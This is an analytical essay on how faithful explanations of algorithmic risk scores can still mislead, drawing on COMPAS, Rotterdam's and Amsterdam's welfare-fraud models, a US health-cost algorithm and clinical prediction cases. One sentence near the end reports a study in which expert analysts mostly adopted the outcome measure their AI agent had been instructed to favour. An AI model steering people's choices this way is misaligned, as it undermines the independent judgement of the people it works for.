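For COMPAS, the answer is probably no. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* lists 137 items, but the developer, now called equivant, said in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Most of the other questions assess what help or supervision a person needs. The statement doesn't name the six inputs, but according to the 2019 documentation that Rudin and colleagues used, the general recidivism score combines two age variables with three subscales (criminal involvement, vocational and educational problems, and substance abuse). Karp notes that a page the developer published in 2020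 adds arrest rate, which may be the sixth input.

But the developer's own descriptions conflict. The 2009 document names criminal associates among the primary factors in the general score, but the list of items directly below omits the associates scale. The 2012 guide repeats the description. *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) also says that the score draws on criminal associates, but its wording is so close to the developer's that it probably isn't independent evidence. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the developer as calling the published equation for the violent score a "clearly informal description". Karp concludes that the risk scales appear to omit associates but that outsiders can't be certain.

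The score is also more complicated than "six inputs" suggests. The three subscales in the general score draw on 4, 12 and 10 questions, so a defendant given "vocational and educational problems" as an explanation still would not know which of 12 answers had counted against him.

The associates scale can still do harm even though the risk score leaves it out. COMPAS reports can show it as a separate bar near the risk scores, and Karp quotes Wisconsin court documents in which judges and lawyers treat such bars as predictions of crime. A faithful attribution for the priest's risk score would give his associates a contribution of zero, but a judge might still keep him in custody because of the bar.

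### Whether there is anything to measure

Psychometricians disagree about what this evidence can establish. In 2004 Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In their view, a network of correlations neither defines validity nor replaces an explanation of how the attribute produces the answers. Two scores can correlate strongly without measuring the same attribute, as height and weight do.

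An oximeter meets this definition because oxygen changes how haemoglobin absorbs light. Skin pigment also affects the reading, so an instrument can be valid in this sense without being invariant. Missed appointments would measure disengagement only if disengagement exists as an attribute and causes people to miss appointments. The agency could investigate this by tracing how a sample of entries came about, and it might learn more from phoning twenty applicants than from another correlation.

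The definition fits poorly with inputs that summarise a person's circumstances. Income and education arguably make up socioeconomic status instead of resulting from it. Having many friends with convictions is at least part of what having criminal associates means. If Borsboom and his colleagues are right, developers shouldn't present such summaries as measurements of a hidden attribute. They could still say exactly what they added up and why, but they shouldn't call even a good summary "valid". Bridgman's operationalism would avoid the problem by giving up the hidden attribute.

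From the 1990s onward, Joel Michell argued that psychologists assume attributes such as ability are quantities without testing the assumption. For a quantity such as length, it makes sense to say that one difference is twice another. But one person may be more anxious than another without there being any amount by which they differ, and scoring them from 1 to 10 doesn't create one. The mathematical theory of conjoint measurement, published in 1964, provides conditions for testing whether an attribute is a quantity, but researchers seldom test them. Many psychologists reply that treating scores as quantities has proved useful enough for prediction.

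For AI inputs, this matters most when a model adds scores or multiplies them by a weight. Suppose one person answers "few" and "most" to two questions about friends, and another answers "half" to both. With codes of 1 to 4, the totals are 2 + 4 = 6 and 3 + 3 = 6. If the developer instead codes "few", "half" and "most" as 10%, 50% and 75%, the totals are 85 and 100, so the second person looks worse. Both codings preserve the order of the answers, but a linear model's explanations of the two cases would depend on which coding the developer chose. A decision tree that uses each answer separately uses only the order, so recoding would not change how it could divide the people in its training data.

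Michell's doubt applies if the agency uses the number of missed appointments to measure disengagement, but not if it only counts absences, since each absence adds one to the count. The formula adds 0.5 for the first absence and 0.5 for the fourth, but none of the agency's records show that the two reflect equal increases in disengagement.

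## What opening the model revealed when the inputs were unclear

Psychometric tests need data that people outside an agency can rarely get. But in the Dutch city of Rotterdam, journalists obtained the training data, the code and the finished model behind the city's welfare-fraud score. They found that one input worked just like the invented agency's comment feature.

### Rotterdam's fraud score

Around 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by their estimated risk of breaking the benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, found that the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people per year on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly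 searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city later released the model, when a court case looked possible. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file accidentally contained the real records, without names or postcodes.

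The records covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It used 315 inputs and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse and WIRED magazine, reports that 54 of these inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgements. One was a rating of a person's ability to convince and influence others. Two caseworkers could easily disagree about that rating, as interviewers in the Pennsylvania study disagreed about attitudes toward convention.

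Caseworkers could also write general observations in a comment field. The city turned any comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect on the score as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed into a risk score.

Another input recorded a person's native language as a number. About half the people had a 0. When the journalists asked what this meant, the city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city did not know.

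### What "comment: 1" would tell someone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city's past investigations had looked like this:

| Comment on file | People | Broke the rules | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Favourable | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| None | 1,000 | 440 | 44% |

A model given only a 1 or a 0 for the comment field learns that 48% of people with a comment (480 of 1,000) broke the rules. A comment adds 4 percentage points to the estimated risk compared with an empty field. An attribution would assign those 4 points to everyone with a comment, and it would be fully faithful to the model.

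People with favourable comments broke the rules 4 points less often than people with no comments, while people with critical comments broke them 16 points more often. The explanation gets the direction of the difference wrong for the first group and greatly understates its size for the second. A one-line formula would have the same problem. A larger model could do better only if other inputs happened to show whether a comment was favourable or critical.

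Someone who read that a caseworker's comment had raised her score would probably assume the caseworker had criticised her. In theory, she could ask for her file and find that the comment was praise. She would then have a strong objection, but to make it she would also need to know that the city coded every comment as 1, which the attribution does not show.

An empty field could count against people too. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the missing comments slightly raised the score of a typical young migrant worker. Caseworkers may have left these fields empty because they found it harder to talk to these clients. If so, an empty field reflected the difficulty of the conversation more than the client's attitude.

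Nobody could say what an attribution to native language 0 meant. The journalists could show that people with this code were over-represented among the high scorers, but having the model did not help them find out who those people were.

### What the journalists could measure

Access to the model did let them measure how it treated different groups. They made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. They repeated the test by changing all the inputs about Dutch proficiency, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to land there as people with good Dutch.

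This method separates the effect of one characteristic from the effects of others that accompany it. In the real records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, so other differences between men and women had been hiding part of the effect. By contrast, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists changed every record to show a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other characteristics that parents shared, which nobody could have worked out from the list of inputs.

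This case strongly supports opening models, but mainly as an argument against secrecy rather than complexity. The journalists needed to run the model on altered records, which they could do without following its 500 trees. Complexity still made their work harder. They found more than 130 dependencies between inputs (for example, a person with two children must also be a parent) and had to respect them to avoid scoring people who could not exist. The effect of an input also varied from person to person, so the average effect of being a woman could not explain why the city had selected a particular woman.

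Age had the most influence on the score, nearly three times as much as the next input, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included just 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. "Your youth raised your score" would have been a clear and faithful explanation, but the pattern it described rested on hardly any evidence. This is a problem for the view that unclear inputs are the main obstacle, because the most influential input was also one of the clearest. The fault was a case of Sullivan's link uncertainty, and it came to light because the journalists had the data.

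The city withheld the outcomes of individual investigations, so it was not possible to tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often. The training data was also unrepresentative, since half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with only about 21% of those the city checked at random. The measurements are therefore good evidence of how the model treated people, but they provide only weak evidence about whether any differences in treatment were justified.

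### A committee that objected to both

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises on the ethics of algorithms, asked a committee of five to consider the Rotterdam model. In El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, the committee concluded that cities could use risk profiles under strict conditions, but criticised both this model and its inputs.

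The committee compared two letters a city might send to explain the model's selection of a resident. If the model used hundreds of decision trees, the city could tell her only that a certain share of them had selected her because of her age and another share because of her living arrangements. If it used a simple profile, the city could tell her that she was between two stated ages and lived with a partner. The committee thought only the second letter gave a resident a practical chance to object.

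Open comment fields were ruled out as inputs because a 1 or a 0 does not convey what a comment means. Traits such as assertiveness were also ruled out because no scoring protocol could make them fully objective. These objections would still apply to a different model. A letter that said "you were selected because your file contains a comment" would be simple but uninformative.

The committee accepted missed appointments as a sign that a resident was not cooperating enough. That seems hasty, because a hospital recorded some London patients as absent from appointments they had never heard about.

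### Whether reading the list of inputs would have been enough

The journalists examined the model years after the city had begun using it. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have found the bias sooner by examining the input categories. They compared the list of 315 inputs, which the city's alderman for work and income had published in a 2021 letter, with the history of Dutch welfare policy. The list included the age at which a woman first gave birth, her number of children, and whether she had to meet a language requirement. From these inputs they built a profile of the person the city apparently thought most suspicious, a woman with a migration background who had become a mother young and had more children than average.

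They also noticed that the list of inputs had nothing about how much benefit people received or whether they were entitled to it, and hardly anything about behaviour apart from missed appointments. Some inputs recorded good reasons for missing an appointment, such as illness or caring for a relative.

This kind of review takes few resources, and it would have raised the right questions. But van Schie and colleagues wrote after Lighthouse had published its results, and their list came with importance figures from a model that already existed. Those figures indicate how much the model used an input, but not whether that input raised or lowered the score. A review would therefore have given officials reasons to test for bias against mothers, but it would not have proved that bias existed.

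Asking before launch what every code meant would probably have worked better for finding unclear inputs, because it would have shown that nobody could explain the 0. But whoever asked would have had to look at the recorded values as well as the names, since "native language" sounds clear.

### Child-welfare screeners and a simple model

The Dutch committee advised cities to use simpler methods, such as logistic regression and L1 regularisation. L1 regularisation adds a penalty during training that pushes many of a formula's weights to zero. The child-welfare screeners mentioned earlier were using a lasso, which is a linear regression with this penalty. Their experience is a useful test of what a simpler model achieves when it still has hundreds of inputs.

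For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. A lasso regression model used 461 features to estimate the likelihood that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and scored each case from 1 to 20. The researchers first watched the screeners work without the model, then gave three teams real past cases with only the score attached. The teams tended to ignore scores they disagreed with, and one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

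The researchers then built a tool with several kinds of explanation and tested it with 12 data or social scientists and 13 screeners. Each participant saw seven written reports of possible abuse, decided whether to send each for investigation, and answered questions about the tool. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and found the list of feature contributions helpful in 91.8% of them, compared with 16.4% for a page where they could change the inputs and see a new score. Nobody in either group named the page explaining how the model works in general as helpful.

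The screeners wanted to know which facts had counted and showed little interest in how the model combined them. That favours the view that inputs matter more than how a model combines them. But this model was linear, and the screeners had only five to ten minutes for each case. They might have been more curious about a model whose scores they could not relate to the listed facts.

Much of the confusion came from the way developers prepare data for a model. The lasso had one feature for a child's age in years and others for age bands, such as "child is less than 1 year old". One of these might contribute a lot and another nothing, although they all described the child's age. The researchers solved this by adding the contributions. For example, if age in years contributed 0.02, being under 1 contributed 0.40 and not being between 1 and 3 contributed −0.05, the screener would see a single line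 for age with a contribution of 0.37. The researchers also reworded false statements as true ones, so that "child has siblings: FALSE" became "child does not have siblings".

The published counts only loosely support the conclusion, which Zytek and colleagues drew in their later paper, that the features caused most of the confusion and distrust. Screeners gave 12 usable reasons for having little or no trust in a prediction:

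- the model ignored a key fact (3)
- the score clashed with their own judgement (3)
- it gave factors the wrong weight (2)
- the information was confusing (2)
- they wanted more information (2)

One screener complained of discrepancies between the written report and the tool. The reports were real, but the researchers had generated the feature values artificially for privacy, so the study may have caused the mismatch. Features also created trust, as 21 of the 41 reasons for trusting a prediction referred to the risk and protective factors shown. The conclusion seems to rest more on a year of conversations than on these numbers. Those conversations are still useful evidence, and the researchers met similar problems in four other fields, but they did not measure whether clearer features led to better decisions.

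### Properties of a good feature

Zytek and colleagues turned these experiences into a taxonomy of ten properties. Three concern the model's needs: a feature should help to predict the target, be in a format the model accepts, and be in the final form that makes the model work best. One is for features that combine several measurements into a familiar idea, such as a student's "participation". The other six are easiest to understand when applied to Rotterdam's two most troublesome inputs:

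| Property | What it requires | "Caseworker left a comment: yes" | "Native language: 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the reader knows | Yes | No |
| Human-worded | The phrasing the reader would naturally use | Yes | No |
| Understandable | A real-world fact the reader can reason about | Yes | No |
| Meaningful | A reason to think it is related to the target | Doubtful | Doubtful |
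| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | Yes | Apparently not |
| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute it from the raw data | Yes | No |

The taxonomy makes the unexplained 0 easy to spot. The comment has almost every property in the table, but two people with the same value may have had opposite things written about them, so stable meaning is a separate requirement. Zytek and colleagues say their list is incomplete and leaves out properties specific to what a feature means, such as whether it causes the outcome.

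Their work suggests that showing people the raw data behind a feature is a partial remedy. Security analysts, for instance, found the relevant lines of a network log more useful than the features developers had derived from them for the model. Rotterdam could have printed each comment beside the 1 that represented it. But readers might then have assumed that the model used the words, so the city would also have had to tell them that the model did not.

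Rewording can mislead in other ways. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could hide the effect of race by merging it into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". The merged line for a child's age avoids this problem because every part of it is about age.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each input (and sometimes for pairs of inputs) and adds them up. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, the model would show which data had led to a flag.

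According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model had just 15 inputs, including total assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality, and dropped age after welfare recipients and their advocates on an advisory council objected.

The first version was nevertheless biased. Lighthouse Reports found that it wrongly flagged 17.68% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70% of Dutch nationals. The city changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and most of this gap disappeared. But when the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The alderman responsible stopped the project that November.

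Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. The journalists report that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, so the two were not compared directly.

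Amsterdam's model was fairly readable and had only 15 inputs, but that did not make it clear why the bias had reversed. The city discovered the reversal by comparing flags with the results of investigations, which it could have done with a model of any complexity. The case also shows the risk of relying on a review of categories, since a reader could not have worked out from the inputs which groups the model would treat worse, let alone that those groups would change.

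The label the model was trained to predict may have been part of the problem. The city used 3,400 past investigations to train the model to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An applicant could learn exactly how much her number of addresses had contributed to the prediction without learning what, if anything, was wrong with her application.

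### The comparison that is missing

None of these cases can show how common such problems are. The journalists were looking for harmful systems, and Rotterdam became their main example because it opened its files. Algorithm Audit chose the same model partly because it was controversial, and the Colorado researchers set out to find what made a model hard to use. Agencies with unremarkable, well-kept records are unlikely to attract this kind of attention.

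The cases also do not separate the effects of unclear inputs from those of complexity. Rotterdam had both problems. The Colorado model was simple but had confusing features, and Amsterdam tried to improve the model and the inputs together. None of the cases had a complex model with carefully defined inputs. The three also differed in what they predicted and who used the explanations, so we cannot tell from comparing them whether unclear inputs or complexity matters more.

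Rotterdam could have run the experiment on its own files, either by keeping the 500 trees and giving favourable and critical comments separate codes, or by keeping the single code and replacing the trees with a short formula of the kind Rudin recommends. With the invented figures above, separate codes would change the contribution from 4 points for everyone to −4 for people with favourable comments and 16 for people with critical ones, while a short formula would leave it at 4 for everyone. That example was designed so that the input is the problem. To find out how often this happens in practice, the city would have to check the comments its caseworkers wrote.

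## What an explanation reports when an input or target is a stand-in

Rotterdam's model received a 1 in place of a caseworker's opinion. Many systems use stand-ins like this, and how a faithful explanation can mislead depends on what the stand-in replaces. It may replace the outcome the developers care about, record what staff did instead of the state a person was in, or carry information about a protected trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

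| Stand-in | What a faithful explanation would list | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Target: next year's medical costs, in place of need for care | Low spending last year lowered the score | The patient needs little care |
| Input about staff behaviour: the hour of a blood test | A test at 4 am raised the estimated risk of death | The blood test found something wrong |
| Input that carries a protected trait: language skills, which often go with ethnic origin | Poor Dutch raised the score, and ethnic origin is not on the list | Ethnic origin made no difference |

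### Medical costs in place of need

US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They use commercial software to find these patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with a main sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra help.

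The algorithm looked fair when judged by costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But diagnoses and laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of costs ranked them below white patients who were no sicker.

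An invented formula shows how this would look in an explanation:

predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.8 × (last year's cost) + $1,000 × (chronic illnesses)

Two patients each have four chronic illnesses. Last year, the first patient's care cost $8,000 and the second's cost $6,200, because she lives far from a clinic and often went without care. The formula predicts $11,400 for the first patient and $9,960 for the second. An attribution would correctly assign the whole $1,440 difference to last year's cost. If the hospital calls the prediction a "risk score", the second patient will probably conclude that she is the healthier of the two.

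Obermeyer and colleagues used two methods to estimate the effect of correcting the bias. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No algorithm could be expected to match that figure, because the swap used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm had to predict.

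They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data. A new target that combined health and cost then reduced the number of extra illnesses among Black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84%.

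This retraining comes close to the experiment that Rotterdam could have run, because it replaced a stand-in and kept the training method the same. It is strong evidence that a bad target can cause harm that a readable model would not prevent. Even a two-line formula would have the same fault if developers fitted it to costs. However, the researchers measured who would get help but not whether anyone understood the scores better.

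### Facts about society in an explanation

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that no description of the model alone can explain why the health algorithm discriminated. They call for a socio-structural explanation, which refers to the institutions, rules and norms around a model. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to give only one A, and Mary gets it. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" doesn't adequately explain her grade, because without that rule several students could have earned an A for such work. The explanation also has to include the rule and that Mary's work was the best. Similarly, an explanation of why Black patients got lower scores than equally sick white patients has to include that unequal access to care keeps spending on Black patients low.

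Smart and Kasirzadeh describe cost as an important feature that an ordinary explanation would highlight. Past costs were among the inputs, but the main fault was in the target. This strengthens their argument, because an attribution divides a prediction among the inputs and so never includes the target.

The number of social facts an explanation needs still depends on the question. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with illnesses, and they removed most of it without settling whether travel, mistrust or doctors' attitudes kept spending low. A hospital trying to close the gap in care, or anyone choosing a new target, would need to know why spending was low. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that poor care and barriers to access also leave illnesses undiagnosed. If this happens more often to Black patients, a count of recorded illnesses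 understates their need too, and even the model whose selected patients were 26.7% Black would select too few of them.

Researchers call this kind of mismatch label bias, and it also occurs outside medicine. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare algorithm meant to detect fraud. Fraud depends on the claimant's intent, which is hard to establish, so the government used any inaccuracy in a claim as the target. A claimant who learned that her changes of address had raised her "fraud score" would think the government suspected her of cheating, but the model had estimated her risk of making any mistake, including an honest one.

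### Records of what doctors did

Hospital records contain traces of doctors' decisions as well as facts about patients. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well those traces predict whether a patient will be alive about three years later. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival. The researchers then compared test results with test timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and any earlier test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and for 118 of those tests, timing predicted survival better than the result did.

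The white blood cell count is one example. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones, probably because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

A patient who saw "white cell count, 4 am" among the reasons for a high risk score might think the count was bad when it was normal. If her doctor ordered the test because he was worried about her, the high score partly reflects his worry, but he may mistake it for a second opinion.

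The hour has a stable meaning as a time of day, but what it indicates about a patient can vary between hospitals. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, notes that hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. On such a ward, a 4 am test may reflect only the schedule. In the Boston data, the clinical setting explained only part of the link between the hour and survival. The review also reports that researchers first attributed daily swings in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later work traced them at least partly to more intensive testing of sicker patients.

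The Boston records date from 2005 and 2006, and each model used a single type of test, so the study does not show how heavily a model with hundreds of inputs would rely on timing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* measures this kind of reliance directly by estimating how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. If an explanation reported that contribution separately, a doctor could see how much of a score came from the patient's blood test results and how much from colleagues' decisions to order the tests.

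### Asthma as a sign of good care

The pneumonia model that Sullivan cites comes from a US research project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project trained several kinds of model to estimate which pneumonia patients might die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

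Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die without intensive care and 5% with it, while 10% of other patients die. If 95% of the asthma patients get intensive care, their overall death rate is:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk by 3.75 percentage points. A doctor who sent an asthma patient home because of this lower prediction would expose her to a 30% risk of death.

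Asthma here stands in for the intensive care that followed it, which was not an input. Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is used for. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) similarly argues that predicted spending can inform insurance prices but still be the wrong basis for deciding who would benefit from more care.

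The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, but they couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

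This episode supports those who blame complexity, because the researchers found the fault by reading a model. The asthma pattern would have improved the model's score on accuracy tests, and a better definition of asthma would not have exposed it. Caruana and colleagues provided further support by fitting a readable model to data from 14,199 patients in the same project. The model was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. The asthma pattern reappeared, but they could remove it by deleting one term.

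Their model also exposed unclear inputs. Its curve for heart rate had such an odd shape that they went back to the data, where 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0. Apparently, whoever prepared the records had entered 0 for every rate between 40 and 120, and also when nobody had measured the rate. Rudin's argument for readable models predicts this kind of discovery.

But people can read a model and still miss such patterns. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, and suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project also had readable models but had not recognised these problems.

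Language models now write much of the code for predictive models, and they often make the same mistake. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictions in child welfare, health care and employment. In each case, the data included people whose outcomes an earlier intervention might have changed, and the aim was to predict what would happen without it. One accepted solution was to learn only from people who had not received the intervention:

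E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Here Y(0) is the outcome without the intervention, Y is the recorded outcome, X stands for the input features, and T = 0 means the person did not receive the intervention. Without a hint, the five newest models produced a suitable method in 2% of health-care responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not solve it in the code. When the request described in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes, they produced a suitable method in 448 of 450 cases.

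The newest models can solve the problem when someone points it out, but their users may not think to point it out. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

Even the accepted solution assumes that people with the same recorded features are comparable whether or not they received the intervention, and that enough of them went without it. In the invented pneumonia example, only 5% of asthma patients went without intensive care. In practice, doctors would probably have chosen the mildest cases to go without it, so a model trained on those patients would still underestimate the danger to the rest.

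### Traits that survive deletion

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by deleting the protected trait from the inputs. This may achieve little when other inputs carry the same information. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people on benefits have a migration background. Of these, 180 have poor Dutch, as do 14 of the other 700. Then 180 of the 194 people with poor Dutch, or 93%, have a migration background. If a model adds 0.5 to the score for poor Dutch, it raises the average score by 0.30 for people with a migration background and by 0.01 for everyone else, even though migration background is not an input.

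Speaking poor Dutch also raised people's scores in Rotterdam. In the invented example, an explanation that listed language and omitted origin would be faithful to the formula. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that people of different origins were equally likely to be investigated.

Language may be more than a stand-in for origin, since someone who struggles with Dutch may make more mistakes on Dutch forms wherever she was born. To separate the two, the city could compare people of the same origin who differ in their Dutch. This requires a record of origin, so a city that deletes origin from all its files also loses the means to check for discrimination.

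Barocas and Selbst warn in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that even extremely careful developers can unintentionally build models that pick out proxies for protected groups. An address often predicts race fairly well, and a person's choice of words may reveal their gender, according to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018). Deleting every such input could leave a model with almost nothing to use. Kusner and Loftus point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020) that even the number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, so researchers must choose between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

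Coston proposes examining the predictions instead of the inputs. Her test checks whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than a forbidden one, after adjusting its predictions to each outcome. Suppose a university's admissions model has an average error of 0.20 when used to predict good grades, 0.22 for employment after graduation and 0.21 for race. The model fails because passing requires a higher error for race than for either of the other outcomes. The real test also allows for chance. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race.

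A sound model can fail the test, so failure does not prove that a model is really predicting race. The test also cannot prove that a model is fair, since the health algorithm might well have passed it. Its scores could predict both costs and illness much better than they predicted race.

### Whether race is one variable

These tests treat race as a single column in a table. Obermeyer and colleagues took race from patients' self-descriptions and counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, whatever else they reported. Kusner and Loftus likewise draw race as a single point in a diagram, with an arrow to, for example, the quality of a defendant's lawyer. Such arrows let researchers trace how discrimination might lead to a guilty verdict.

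Others doubt that race can be a single cause. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described it in 2016 as a "bundle of sticks" with many elements, including skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can study some of these separately, for instance by changing the name on a job application. Kusner and Loftus accept part of this point, but note that few aspects of such a complex concept are as easy to change as a name, so experiments can underestimate discrimination. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann went further in 2020. They argued that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category. If the same is true of race, one cannot change a person's race in a diagram and leave everything else the same.

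In the health study, Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, but $1,144 less than white patients with the same particular illnesses. Which figure better represents the effect of race depends partly on whether having different illnesses is part of the disadvantage or a separate fact about the patients.

The dispute is less of a problem for audits. To find that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score, the researchers needed only a consistent way of sorting patients into groups. But when an explanation gives race a contribution of zero, it shows only that the model did not use the race column. The model may still have used many of the things that make up race.

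### When people learn what counts

A stand-in's meaning can also change once people know that it matters. This is most likely when people who can influence an entry care about the result and can change the entry more easily than the thing it stands for. A diagnosis, for example, is easier to influence than age, which nobody can change. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses.

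Suppose that, before such payments, doctors record only 40 severe cases of depression, and half of these patients later need hospital care. After the payments begin, doctors also record 60 milder cases, and 10% of these patients later need hospital care. The share of diagnosed patients who need hospital care falls from 50% to (20 + 6) / 100 = 26%. A model trained on the old records would still treat the diagnosis as a sign of a 50% risk, and its explanations would describe the model as faithfully as before.

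The corrected health algorithm could also give hospital staff a reason to record more chronic illnesses if the hospital received more money for patients with high scores. A target based on illness is fairer than one based on cost, but it could be easier to inflate.

Officials can adjust entries too. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) cites research on how criminal justice staff adjust risk scores to match what they already believe about an offender. Most of Rotterdam's caseworkers probably did not know that their comments affected a score. Telling them would have made the system more open, but it could also have changed what they wrote.

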